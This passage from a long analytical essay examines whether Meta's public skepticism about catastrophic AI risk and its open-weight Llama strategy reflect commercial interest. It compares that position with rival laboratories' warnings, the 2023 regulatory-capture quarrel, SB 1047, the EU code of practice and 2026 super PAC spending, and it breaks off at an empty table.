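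Specialists disagreed about whether the strategy made business sense. Abhishek Nagaraj, a business professor at Berkeley, told Goldman that its benefit to Meta was "the big puzzle" and that the strategy was hard to justify on purely economic grounds. Shweta Khajuria, a financial analyst who covers Meta, called it "a stroke of genius". Their disagreement makes it harder to believe that Meta's leaders adopted the strategy, and a whole outlook on AI risk with it, just for the money. Zuckerberg may have seen a profit that Nagaraj did not, or he may have liked openness enough to proceed without being sure of one.

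Spolsky himself was careful about inferring motives from results. He first explained Netscape's decision to give away its web browser as a strategy, since it suited the company's business of selling server software. He then admitted that Netscape's managers probably had little idea what they were doing, and that the programmers had "only coincidentally" come up with a scheme that served the company. Sun Microsystems hurt its own business by giving away software that helped to make its expensive computers interchangeable with cheaper ones, and he put this down to hatred of Microsoft.

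### What Meta kept for itself

Meta placed commercial restrictions on Llama 2. Its license barred everyone from using the model to improve a competing language model, and it required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request separate permission, which Meta could refuse at its discretion. The user limit applied only to companies that had that many users in the month before the release, so a start-up that grew past it later would not need permission. Fortune (2023) wrote that the limit struck "an ironic off note" beside the announcement's altruistic tone. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* still includes the limit.

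Goldman describes the clause as a way to deter Meta's largest competitors. Zuckerberg, however, told Patel that he was happy for Microsoft or Amazon to use Llama, but that Meta should have a share of the revenue if they resold it through their cloud services. The limit forced them to negotiate. Both accounts could be true, since Meta could use the clause either to refuse competitors permission or to charge them for it.

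The revenue sharing became news in March 2025 through a lawsuit by thirteen authors who accused Meta of training Llama on pirated copies of their books. *Meta has revenue sharing agreements with Llama AI model hosts, filing reveals* (2025) reported that a newly unredacted filing showed Meta takes a percentage of what hosting companies earn from Llama, and contrasted this with Zuckerberg's statement that selling access was not Meta's business model. Zuckerberg left the revenue sharing out of his essay, but he had told investors about such deals in April 2024, three months before he wrote it, and had told Patel that he did not know how significant they would become.

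Commercial copying is harder to defend under copyright law, so each side in the lawsuit had a reason to describe Llama as it did. Meta's lawyers wrote that it hoped "one day to recoup its significant investment". *Plaintiffs' Summary Judgment Reply and Opposition to Meta Summary Judgment* (2025) called this soft-pedaling and described Llama as a calculated bet on enormous profits. The judge ruled for Meta on the copying of the books for training but agreed with the authors suing Meta on this point, writing in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) that Llama was free to download but "ultimately developed for commercial reasons".

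He also cited Meta's internal forecasts. The company expected generative AI to bring in $2 billion to $3 billion in 2025 and between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over ten years. The 2025 forecast was at most 1.5 percent of Meta's actual revenue that year. These figures cover all of Meta's generative AI, so they cannot show how much the company hoped to gain from open weights.

### What the interest predicts about beliefs

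If Meta profits from publishing models, its leaders are likely to oppose laws that would stop it. By July 2024 legislators had proposed several bills, including SB 1047 in California and the ENFORCE Act in Congress, that would have limited which models companies could publish. Meta could not expect Llama to remain a standard if such limits kept it from releasing new versions. Zuckerberg's essay defended open release when his company needed that defense. Commercial interest would explain this well, but so would a sincere belief in openness.

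The link between this interest and disbelief in catastrophic AI risk is weaker. A person can fear future models and still see no harm in publishing current ones. Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook with Zuckerberg and became a major funder of AI safety work, told Goldman that he was not against open language models but did not think it appropriate "to keep releasing ever more powerful versions". Zuckerberg could have held that view in 2023 and still released Llama 2 in good conscience.

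The senators who complained about the first Llama were worried about fraud, malware and harassment. Someone who doesn't believe in superintelligence can still want a law against making those crimes easier. Even if Meta had persuaded the public that AI would not cause extinction, it would still have had to answer the senators' complaints to protect open release.

Some fears about AI support the case for open models. Zuckerberg told Patel that the thought of an untrustworthy government or company having a far stronger AI than everyone else kept him up at night. His remedy was to make good open models widely available, which Meta already planned to do. A company that gives its models away has a reason to stress the danger of concentrated power and say less about the danger of wide access. People can have this bias about which risks deserve attention without thinking that AI is harmless.

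LeCun's skepticism suits Meta's interests less well than critics tend to assume. He kept doubting that language models would lead to truly intelligent machines while Meta was spending billions on them. A view designed to suit Meta would have been that its models would soon be immensely powerful and perfectly safe.

Still, releasing open weights gives a company a reason to prefer believing that AI risk is low. A release can't be undone, so even a small chance of catastrophe is a serious argument against publishing a much stronger model. A leader who thinks the chance is negligible never has to weigh that argument against the savings and the common standard that a release could bring, which could encourage motivated reasoning.

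In the interview with Patel, Zuckerberg said AI was unlikely to get out of control suddenly, because the need for chips and energy would slow it down, but he did not rule it out. He was more concerned with fraud and violence, which he expected to remain the main harms for the next generation of models and perhaps the one after. He also said he had not promised to release everything. Meta would keep a model closed if there were "some qualitative change" in what it could do and Meta felt that releasing it would be irresponsible.

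Patel asked what such a change would look like. Zuckerberg said this was hard to answer in the abstract, but that the test was whether Meta could mitigate the harm. Patel objected that anyone with the weights can remove the safety training, and gave the example of a model that could help someone grow smallpox. Zuckerberg agreed that this was an issue and suggested leaving certain knowledge out of the training. He also conceded that a sufficiently bad actor could be a risk if nobody else had an AI that could counter the threat. Patel said he wished Meta would write down in advance, as other laboratories had, which capabilities would stop a release. Zuckerberg called this "a fair point on the existential risk side" and returned to present harms.

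A promise like this commits a company to little when the company itself decides whether the condition has been met. Yet Zuckerberg didn't need to make it if he only wanted to convince people that open release would always be safe. By making it, he gave critics a standard to hold him to and accepted their main premise, that a model could be too dangerous to publish. He sounds like someone who thinks the risk is far off and has not worked out what he would do if it came closer.

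Zuckerberg also attached a commercial condition. When Patel asked whether he would publish a model that cost $10 billion to develop if it were totally safe, he replied, "As long as it's helping us then yeah." So Meta might stop publishing because a model was dangerous or because publishing no longer helped the business, and an outsider could easily mistake one reason for the other. Zuckerberg scorned investors who assumed that openness was a temporary phase, comparing them to Romans who could imagine peace only as a pause between wars. But Meta did turn away from open weights in 2025, when Bloomberg's *Inside Meta's Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) reported that the company was preparing a model it could charge for. It partly returned to open weights in 2026.

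## The accusations exchanged in 2023 and 2024

In the last days of October 2023, three months after Meta released Llama 2, LeCun accused the heads of three rival laboratories of letting commercial interests shape what they said about AI risk. Critics made much the same accusation against him. The quarrel took place on X, just before the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

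### LeCun's accusation and Hassabis's reply

LeCun was responding to an accusation. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk and other global dangers. On 29 October he asked LeCun for arguments, saying that the case for existential risk "can't be refuted with snark and corporate lobbying alone". He presumably meant Meta's lobbying. In a reply reproduced by DailyAI, LeCun wrote that Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, were "the ones doing massive corporate lobbying at the moment" and were attempting regulatory capture. He also said that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open research.

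LeCun wrote in the post that if the campaign worked, the real catastrophe would be a few companies on the American West Coast and in China controlling AI. He also seemed offended on behalf of his profession. Tangermann's *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It* quotes him as saying that AI is not "some natural phenomenon beyond our control", since people he and Tegmark knew were building it and could choose to build it well. According to The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*, he thought that calls to regulate research implied that these people were incompetent, reckless, self-destructive or evil.

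Hassabis answered two days later. "I pretty much disagree with most of those comments from Yann," he told CNBC, in an interview carried by NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim*. He denied seeking regulatory capture and said he worried about present harms such as deepfakes, misuse of AI by bad actors, and, in the longer term, the difficulty of keeping very capable systems under control. He wanted to discuss rules early rather than "on the eve of some of these dangerous things happening".

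LeCun was right that DeepMind had influence, since it was closely advising the British government before the summit. Hassabis also said that misuse raised questions about who should have access to AI systems, and such questions could easily lead to restrictions on open weights. But someone who sincerely feared misuse would raise the same questions. Hassabis's denial is also weak evidence, because he would have denied the charge whether or not it was true.

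The word "capture" also fits some rules better than others. On 1 November LeCun wrote that regulating products was fine but objected to regulating research, particularly through "arbitrary limits on computation levels". Two days earlier President Biden had signed an executive order that singled out models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, more than anyone was known to have used. Few small companies could afford that much computation, so the threshold would have been a poor way to keep them out of the market, although a government could lower it later. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* argued that not every safety rule amounts to capture and that even challengers to the biggest companies were asking the government to intervene. Near the end of the summit Meta joined OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in signing a non-binding agreement to let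 governments test models before release.

### Ng, Hinton and the word "lying"

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, had just made a blunter version of LeCun's charge in the Australian Financial Review. He accused some large companies of insincerity, saying they did not want free open-source rivals and were therefore "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". Ng was more careful about Altman, whom he had taught at Stanford. Hogg (2023), in *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears*, quotes Ng as saying of Altman, "I can't read his mind". Ng then added that many large companies would find it convenient not to face free competitors.

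Hinton replied that Ng was calling the idea of extinction a big-tech conspiracy, and that this did not fit with his own decision to leave Google so that he could speak freely about the threat. This is a good answer to the claim that companies made the fear up, but a weaker one to what Ng actually said, because a company can exploit a fear that honest people hold. LeCun allowed for this in his response to Hinton. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) reports him as saying that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to protect their business by banning open research and open models.

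That version of the charge is compatible with Hinton's honesty and with any number of other sincere warnings. Evidence for it would have to come from the companies themselves, such as what they asked lawmakers to do or what their executives wrote in private. LeCun named the companies' leaders in his posts and described their aim, but he offered no evidence of that kind there.

Hinton also gave up less by leaving Google than his reply suggested. He later told Zhao, in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, that he had always planned to retire at 75 and was leaving anyway. Still, leaving freed him from having to please an employer, and that alone makes his later warnings hard to explain by commercial interest.

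LeCun at first seemed to agree with Ng that some companies were lying. He posted, with a smiling emoji, that at least one Big Tech company was releasing its models and "not lying about AI existential risk". But he then wrote, in a post quoted by VentureBeat, "Lying is a big word that I haven't used," and granted that some of the rival leaders were "genuinely worried". He thought they exaggerated, and that an "unwarranted superiority complex" led them to believe that they could be trusted with AI and the public could not. He had made the same complaint before, calling the attitude "incredibly arrogant", according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*. His considered view was closer to an accusation of motivated reasoning, since people can sincerely believe that only their own company is fit to build something dangerous, even though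 the belief is convenient for them.

Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, also accused Big Tech, although she had no AI model to sell. She wrote that companies were using a "quasi-religious ideology" about existential risk to promote their products and strengthen their position. This suggests that companies could profit from alarm even without new laws, because a product seems more impressive if people think it might end the world.

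### The same charge against LeCun

Critics had already turned the charge on LeCun in the spring of 2023, when he argued on Twitter with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who had been warning about superintelligence for about two decades. LeCun had suggested that society could control very intelligent machines much as the law controls corporations. Readers who discussed the exchange on an internet forum were scornful. They thought Facebook's recommendation system was a good example of what corporations get away with, and that a senior Meta employee ought to know that. Two of them cited the novelist Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to convince a man of a point "when his salary depends on his not understanding it".

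Sinclair's remark describes motivated reasoning, because the man in it really does not understand. Another commenter suspected something closer to insincerity, arguing that LeCun probably assumes someone in Meta's personnel department reads all his posts, and that few people in that position would say things that hurt their company. Someone replied that LeCun could have stayed silent, that Meta was hardly telling him how much time to spend ridiculing people who worried about AI, and that his zeal looked personal.

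The reply is strong, because an employee who privately shared the fear and wanted to keep his job had an easy way to do so, and LeCun did not take it. The commenter who had raised the personnel department answered that pressure might still affect what LeCun conceded during an argument. If he met a point he could not rebut, he might think of having to explain himself at work and complain about fearmongering instead. That could happen to anyone with an employer, but it was only a guess about LeCun, who in 2019 had publicly conceded to Russell, on Facebook's own site, that nobody can foresee every effect of a fixed goal.

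Tegmark preferred to compare technology companies with tobacco companies. He explained the comparison most fully in a podcast interview in July 2022, before ChatGPT was released (Wiblin and Harris, *Max Tegmark on how a ‘put-up-or-shut-up’ resolution*). Scientists reported in the 1950s that smoking causes lung cancer, he said, but the tobacco companies were so rich and powerful that decades passed before governments did much about it. Oil companies later paid to create doubt in the same way. He thought technology companies had begun to do the same by funding AI researchers, and cited a paper by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla. Nobody would accept Marlboro booths at a public health conference, he said, yet Facebook and Google have booths at the largest AI conference of the year. Tegmark later recommended the paper to the journalist David Sirota, who applied the comparison in *Big Tech Is The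 New Big Tobacco* to companies that expected to profit from a technology that might kill everyone.

Tegmark was talking about Google as much as Facebook, so his comparison was not originally aimed at risk skeptics. He also used "regulatory capture" to mean that the tobacco companies had escaped rules, while LeCun used the term a year later for companies that wanted to write the rules.

People who compare LeCun's doubts about AI risk to the tobacco companies' tactics are assuming that he is wrong. The tobacco companies' doubts became a scandal because scientists had good evidence that cigarettes kill. In 2023 there was no comparable evidence that AI would cause a catastrophe, and leading researchers disagreed about whether it could. The comparison does seem to suit Meta in that its executives were also casting doubt on a danger. In the week of the Bletchley summit, Nick Clegg, the company's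 president of global affairs, likened fear of AI to past moral panics about video games, radio and the bicycle.

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, turned the tobacco comparison against AI executives who warn of future harms. He argued that tobacco executives asked for more research into present harms, whereas AI executives talk up future ones to distract lawmakers from discrimination and deepfakes. As evidence, he pointed out that none of the executives who called for a moratorium on new models in March 2023 observed it. That is fair evidence of inconsistency, though a company that stopped alone would have lost ground to those that did not. Kayser-Bril also remarked that even the nuclear industry never tried to exaggerate its own dangers. This seems to weaken his argument, since more industries would presumably talk up the risks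 of their products if doing so were good business.

### What the press said, and what LeCun answered

Some press coverage in 2024 did little more than point out Meta's commercial interest. After LeCun told the Wall Street Journal in October that the threat from AI was "complete B.S.", 80 Level's *Chief Meta Researcher Describes Concerns Over AI as "Complete BS"* called his conflict of interest "just too apparent to ignore", and PC Gamer made a similar point. But LeCun also said in the interview that building ever larger data centers, as Meta was doing, was the wrong way to improve AI, a view that hardly served the company's interest.

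Robert Wright had taken a different approach in March. In *Meta's Dangerously Carefree AI Chief*, Wright (2024) mentioned LeCun's position at Meta as a reason his opinions mattered, but criticized them on grounds that didn't depend on who employed him. LeCun had said that people worry about AI only because they believe in a "hard take-off", in which a machine becomes superintelligent and dooms humanity almost at once. Wright answered that many opponents of open models fear something more ordinary, such as terrorists using AI to engineer a biological weapon. He was undecided about open models himself and called LeCun's free-speech case for them "pretty strong".

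In the October 2023 posts that the press quoted, LeCun presented Meta as the honest exception and did not discuss what it might gain from open models. He came closest to answering the charge when he admitted to TIME that year that working at Meta colored his opinion to some extent. The Decoder defended him. It acknowledged that Meta might want its models to become a kind of operating system for AI, as Google's Android is for phones, but argued that a researcher of LeCun's standing could choose his employers, so his statements should reflect his own beliefs. It added that he might even have started Meta's open strategy himself.

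Later accounts that LeCun pressed for the release of Llama 2 support part of this defense. It is a good defense against the charge of insincerity. But someone who can choose his employer may choose one that suits his opinions, and its interests may still influence his views once he is there. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei could use the same defense, since each helped found the laboratory he runs.

### One argument used twice

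Written out as premises and conclusions, the charges against the rivals and against Meta look like this.

| Step | Against the rival laboratories | Against Meta |
|---|---|---|
| What they say | Altman, Hassabis and Amodei say that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. | LeCun and Clegg say that such fears are greatly exaggerated. |
| What they gain | If lawmakers agree, they may pass rules that large closed laboratories can afford and open developers cannot. | If lawmakers agree, they will leave Meta free to publish its models and use AI in its products. |
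| General premise | People tend to say what serves their interests. | People tend to say what serves their interests. |
| Conclusion about motive | The three say it because it serves their companies. | The two say it because it serves Meta. |
| Conclusion about AI | Nobody need take the warning seriously. | Nobody need take the reassurance seriously. |

The accusations in the two columns involve different people and different opinions, but the reasoning is the same. Anyone who accepts one accusation purely because of its form must also accept the other.

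The final step in both arguments is a circumstantial ad hominem, which rejects a claim by pointing to the speaker's interests instead of addressing the grounds for the claim. If this step meant that what the speaker says is false, accepting both arguments would make the fears both unfounded and well founded. If it meant only that the speaker's word is worthless, neither side's word would count for anything. Neither LeCun nor Tegmark relied on this step alone. LeCun wrote in the same quarrel that he had made many arguments against the doomsday scenarios, and Tegmark had begun by asking for such arguments.

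The step from the general premise to the motive is weak too, since a convenient view may have another cause.

Whether the speakers stand to gain is a factual question, and on it the case against Meta is simpler than the case against OpenAI. Meta benefits directly if people are calm about AI risk. Alarm would benefit OpenAI only if lawmakers responded with rules that hurt its competitors more than they hurt OpenAI and did not seriously slow its own work. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have the lawyers and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process that would be much harder for a start-up, but they also have "the most to lose from an AI slowdown". Taken at face value, Sinclair's remark suggests that the head of any AI company would have trouble seeing the danger, so a commercial explanation of the warnings has to be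 more elaborate, like LeCun's or Whittaker's.

Companies can also easily go from being accused to accusing others. Business Today (2026) reported in April on a leaked memo attributed to Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, which described Anthropic's message as "built on fear, restriction" and the idea that a small elite should control AI. LeCun had accused OpenAI of much the same thing in 2023, and he accused Anthropic of it in November 2025.

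### Where the two cases differ

Several prominent people who warned of an AI catastrophe in 2023 had no AI company to protect. Bengio worked at a university. He had advised Microsoft and collaborated with IBM (Fortune, 2023), and a determined critic could call the Microsoft role a conflict of interest, since Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor. But an old advisory role does little to explain why he wanted governments to register and track the companies building the systems he warned about. Tegmark also worked at a university, though he had overseen $9 million in research grants paid for by Musk, who founded an AI company in 2023. These connections are much weaker than a salary from one of the companies that LeCun accused.

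The skeptics also had disinterested allies, such as Whittaker. LeCun claimed that most academics supported open research and development, but even if he was right, that doesn't make them skeptics, because a person can want research to stay open and still worry about where it leads. Since there were independent people on both sides, commercial interest cannot explain every case of either opinion.

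The warnings are also older than some of the companies. Tegmark's institute held its first conference on AI safety and published an open letter on the subject in January 2015, eleven months before OpenAI was founded and six years before Anthropic was. Neither company can have invented the fear to protect its products, though both may have found it useful later. DeepMind's case is less clear, since Google had bought it in 2014. LeCun can make a similar defence, because he was already playing down fears of robot overlords in his first weeks at Facebook. These dates weaken the claim that business interests created either side's opinions, but they do little to explain why each side kept them.

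Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, but no skeptic is known to have left an AI company in order to say that AI is safe. This is not evidence that the skeptics are less sincere, because they would seldom need to resign to say so. Few employers object to hearing that their product is safe.

### What researchers say about accusations of capture

Wei, Ezell and colleagues examined the accusation in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a paper presented at a 2024 conference on AI and ethics. They interviewed 17 experts on AI policy in January and February of that year, and did not approach anyone then affiliated with a company developing general-purpose AI. Their introduction questions the sincerity of some talk about regulatory capture, particularly when companies make accusations "that seem to serve their own interests". Their examples include LeCun,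 Altman, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. But Wei and colleagues do not show that any of them were insincere, and infer it from their interests, as LeCun did with his rivals.

A more useful definition counts a policy as regulatory capture only if it harms the public interest and industry influence brought it about. On this definition, LeCun's accusation depends on whether advanced AI is dangerous, which was the question he was arguing about. If advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, a licensing rule might be good policy, and so not capture, even if Altman made money from it. Likewise, Meta's resistance to a rule would lead to capture only if the public needed the rule.

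LeCun meant the classic form of regulatory capture, in which established companies seek strict rules to keep out newcomers. Most of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed were more worried that companies would obtain weak rules or none. One described industry attempts to weaken the European Union's AI Act through a broad exemption for open-source models. Such an exemption would suit a company in Meta's position. Others mentioned industry self-regulation, which would suit nearly all AI companies.

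Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy by early 2024, although many were concerned about how much influence companies had. Wei and colleagues warned that accusations of capture can be premature while the rules are still under debate, and therefore confusing or counterproductive. LeCun made his accusation the day before Biden signed the executive order. He accused his rivals only of attempting capture, which could be true even if they failed, but he would still have needed to show what they were asking governments for.

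## Meta compared with its rivals on AI risk and regulation

In December 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely collected public statements about human extinction by the heads of the largest technology companies, and most resembled Zuckerberg's. Elon Musk was the only one of them who had plainly said that AI might end humanity. The other prominent corporate warnings came from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. If such warnings were as good for business as LeCun's charge of regulatory capture implies, the heads of the largest companies should have been eager to give them.

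### What the chief executives said

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told WIRED in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that rivals people in every area. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, said in 2018 that the idea of an AI overlord killing everyone was overhyped, and in late 2023 he thought AI was much more likely to save people than to destroy them. His successor as chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote to shareholders about benefits that would astound everyone and did not mention extinction. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told a New Yorker writer that AI was "no different than how microwaves work" and that he had never worried about it.

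Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power and sell access to closed models through it, and Nvidia sells chips. Their leaders' calm about AI risk cannot come from a need to protect open weights, so Meta's leaders may not have needed that motive either. Like Meta, though, these companies all do better when customers and governments are comfortable with AI. The comparison therefore weakens the claim that Meta's leaders dismiss AI risk to protect Llama, but not the broader claim that they dismiss it out of commercial interest.

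Microsoft fits LeCun's argument least well. As OpenAI's main investor, it should have gained from any rules that protected closed laboratories from free competitors, yet its chief executive, Satya Nadella, did not emphasize the danger. Views within these companies also differed. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, signed a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told *60 Minutes* that year that the downside was humanity losing control of the technology at some point.

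Lovely also noticed that some founders who used to warn of catastrophe had softened their tone as their companies grew. In February 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In late 2023 he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct," and his September 2024 essay on the coming age of AI did not mention extinction. Lovely thought Amodei was the most genuinely worried of the group apart from Musk. In October 2024 Amodei published a 14,000-word essay on how well AI might turn out, partly to counter his reputation as a doomer.

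Lovely explained this by the pressure that growing companies face from investors, lawyers and regulators, though he allowed that the founders' views might have changed as they watched the technology develop. A harsher reading is that Altman used fear while OpenAI needed attention and funding, then stopped once the company needed customers. If commercial interests had any effect on these men's public statements by 2024, they seem to have made the statements calmer. That gives the charge against Meta some support, because the same pressure presumably works on Zuckerberg. It also suggests that the pressure can change what an executive emphasizes without changing what he thinks. An employee at one of the leading laboratories told Lovely that the founders' concern was usually genuine in very private settings.

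By July 2026 the founders were asking for regulation again, in much more detail. Axios compared proposals that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had published within five weeks of one another. Amodei wanted a federal agency modeled on the one that certifies aircraft, with the power from its first day to block a model's release. Hassabis preferred a standards body funded by the industry and overseen by the government, like the one that supervises American stockbrokers. Its reviews would be voluntary at first but could later become a condition of access to the market. Altman proposed an international forum led by the United States and modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would certify companies and countries, and use access to advanced models as leverage over them.

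All three wanted outsiders to test the most powerful models before public release, and none wanted broad restrictions on the rest of AI. Their proposals are hard to dismiss as hype, since an agency with the powers Amodei proposed could stop Anthropic from selling its main product. But the American government had already restricted or delayed access to new models twice that summer, once with Anthropic's and once with OpenAI's. A company that has been through this may want a predictable procedure whatever it thinks about the risk of extinction. Nadella, who had been unworried in 2023, publicly praised Hassabis's plan.

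Zuckerberg moved in the opposite direction, first with his August essay and then by refusing to support a coordinated slowdown. In 2024 Meta's public statements had been typical of a large technology company. By 2026 they differed from those of its three closest rivals, although Huang still agreed with Zuckerberg.

### California's SB 1047

In 2024 the companies had to take positions on an actual bill, California's Senate Bill 1047. Written by state senator Scott Wiener, it applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train and took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, the same threshold as in Biden's executive order. A press release from Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), describes two core provisions. A developer would have to evaluate such a model for foreseeable risks before releasing it, and be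 able to shut down a model in its own possession.

The bill also protected employees who reported dangers and let the state's attorney general sue if a company's AI caused a catastrophe. Lawmakers softened it late in the process. According to IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, one amendment changed the standard for developers from "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe to "reasonable care", and others added protections for open-source models.

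According to an official analysis for the California State Assembly, the shutdown rule covered only models that developers themselves controlled, and downloaded models would not contain a kill switch. The rule had looked alarming for open-weight models because a developer cannot shut down copies on other people's computers.

Liability was the harder problem. If a customer asks a closed model for help attacking a power grid, the company running it may notice and can cut the customer off. A company that has published the weights can't detect such requests or cut off access when others run the model themselves. For a sufficiently dangerous model, taking reasonable care might have meant not publishing the weights.

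The bill would not have affected Llama as it stood in the summer of 2024. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* reported that Meta had used 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train its largest model, which had 405 billion parameters. The bill's threshold was about 2.6 times as high. Each generation of models was taking far more computation than the last, so the next Llama would probably have crossed it.

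Meta opposed the bill. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes a letter in which Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and of a requirement to meet standards that did not yet exist. Meta also objected that developers could be held responsible for what other people did with their technology, GovTech reported. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors, replied that a company that imposed a severe risk on the public without good justification should be prepared to take responsibility for the consequences.

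Nothing in Sherman's letter is inconsistent with fearing superintelligence. He wrote that Meta shared Wiener's goal of developing the most capable models safely, but he objected to who would carry the burden. Organizations without an advertising business to protect were also uneasy. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, joined Hugging Face and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, in writing to Wiener about their concerns and stressing the benefits of open source.

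Makers of closed models did not face the problem of liability for published weights, but Google and Microsoft also opposed the bill. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reported that opponents warned of costs that could cripple start-ups. That worry was odd because the bill applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train, though start-ups might have feared losing access to larger companies' open models. The Markup also reported that the letters from Meta, Microsoft and Google contained little about protecting whistleblowers.

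OpenAI opposed the bill in August. This looked like a reversal, because Altman had asked the United States Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license powerful AI models. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. A company can sincerely prefer one national law to fifty state laws, but Congress was not close to passing one. Wiener said that OpenAI's letter did not criticize any provision of his bill.

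Anthropic was a hesitant exception. It had asked for amendments and got many of them. On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain of this. Musk, whose company xAI would also have been subject to the bill, supported it more plainly.

LeCun could have quoted Anthropic's letter, in which the company called the burden of compliance feasible "for companies like ours". But the $100 million threshold, like the one in Biden's order, exempted nearly all smaller rivals, and Anthropic was accepting legal duties that most of its larger competitors were trying to avoid.

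Some of the companies' people disagreed with them. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported that about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed a statement supporting the bill, because they believed the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks. Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

The journalist Dylan Matthews was surprised that anyone found the companies' resistance odd. In a comment reproduced in *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211*, he called businesses opposing rules for their own products "the most classic story in all of politics", while granting that some regulations are bad. The observation applies to Meta as much as to OpenAI. An oil company may fight a safety rule even though its workers and managers know that refineries can explode.

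### The European code of practice

Meta was more isolated in Europe the following year. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Signing was voluntary, but the code was based on a binding law, the AI Act, and gave signatories a simple way to show that they were complying with it. A company that refused to sign still had to obey the law and show its compliance by other means.

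The code has chapters on transparency and copyright, and a third on safety and security that applies only to the most powerful models. Developers who accept that chapter agree to assess and reduce risks such as help with biological or chemical weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and loss of human control. The AI Act presumes that a model poses risks this serious if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Training Meta's largest Llama model took almost four times that many, which was still well below California's threshold.

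Eight days after the code came out, Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced that the company would not sign any of it. He wrote that Europe was heading down the wrong path on AI, that the code created legal uncertainty for developers, and that some of its measures went far beyond the AI Act. He thought the code would slow the development of advanced AI in Europe and hold back European businesses that wanted to build on that technology, and he noted that dozens of large European companies had asked for the law to be delayed. His objections were legal and economic, and did not depend on AI being unable to cause a catastrophe.

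OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all signed. Google signed but warned that the rules might slow AI in Europe, which was close to Kaplan's complaint. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Mistral, a French company that, like Meta, had built its reputation on open weights, signed the code, so publishing weights did not by itself make signing impossible. Microsoft and Amazon also signed, although their best-known leaders had been as dismissive of the risk of extinction as anyone at Meta, which suggests that skepticism alone was not enough to make a company refuse.

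The code's copyright chapter may explain more, because signatories promise to keep their data-collecting software away from websites known for piracy, and Meta was then in court over its use of pirated books. This is a guess about Meta's motive, since Kaplan did not single out that chapter. But xAI accepted only the code's safety commitments, which shows that a company could object strongly to the code for reasons unrelated to catastrophic AI risk.

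### Money in the 2026 elections

In 2025 Meta also began setting up super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Engadget's *Meta to launch national super PAC against AI regulation* described the largest, the American Technology Excellence Project, which was to support pro-AI candidates for state office from both parties. Meta had started a similar committee for California a few weeks earlier. State legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI proposals that year, and Meta argued that these could hurt the United States in competing with China.

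The reported total of $65 million was spread over four committees. The American Technology Excellence Project received $45 million and the California group $20 million. *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026) cites a New York Times report that these two committees refunded $25 million to Meta in July and August 2026. A spokesperson called the refunds "adjustments" and would not say more.

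That left Meta's total contribution to the committees at $40 million, including whatever they had already spent. About $1.2 million went to support Xavier Becerra, the Democratic candidate for governor of California. The Texas Tribune reported that a committee backed by Meta had spent more than $1.2 million on state primaries in Texas, where the company owns data centers.

In California, Google and Meta both funded a super PAC that focused on the state legislature, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). Google did so despite Hassabis's warnings and his proposal for a new standards body. Johnson and Kimelman calculated in *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (2026) that technology interests provided at least 20 percent of all contributions to outside groups in the state's legislative races.

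The larger contest was over Congress, between two networks of super PACs. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national standard that would override state laws. Public First wants stronger safeguards, and its affiliated non-profit, Public First Action, wants states to keep their authority over AI.

| Network | Largest known sources | Money |
|---|---|---|
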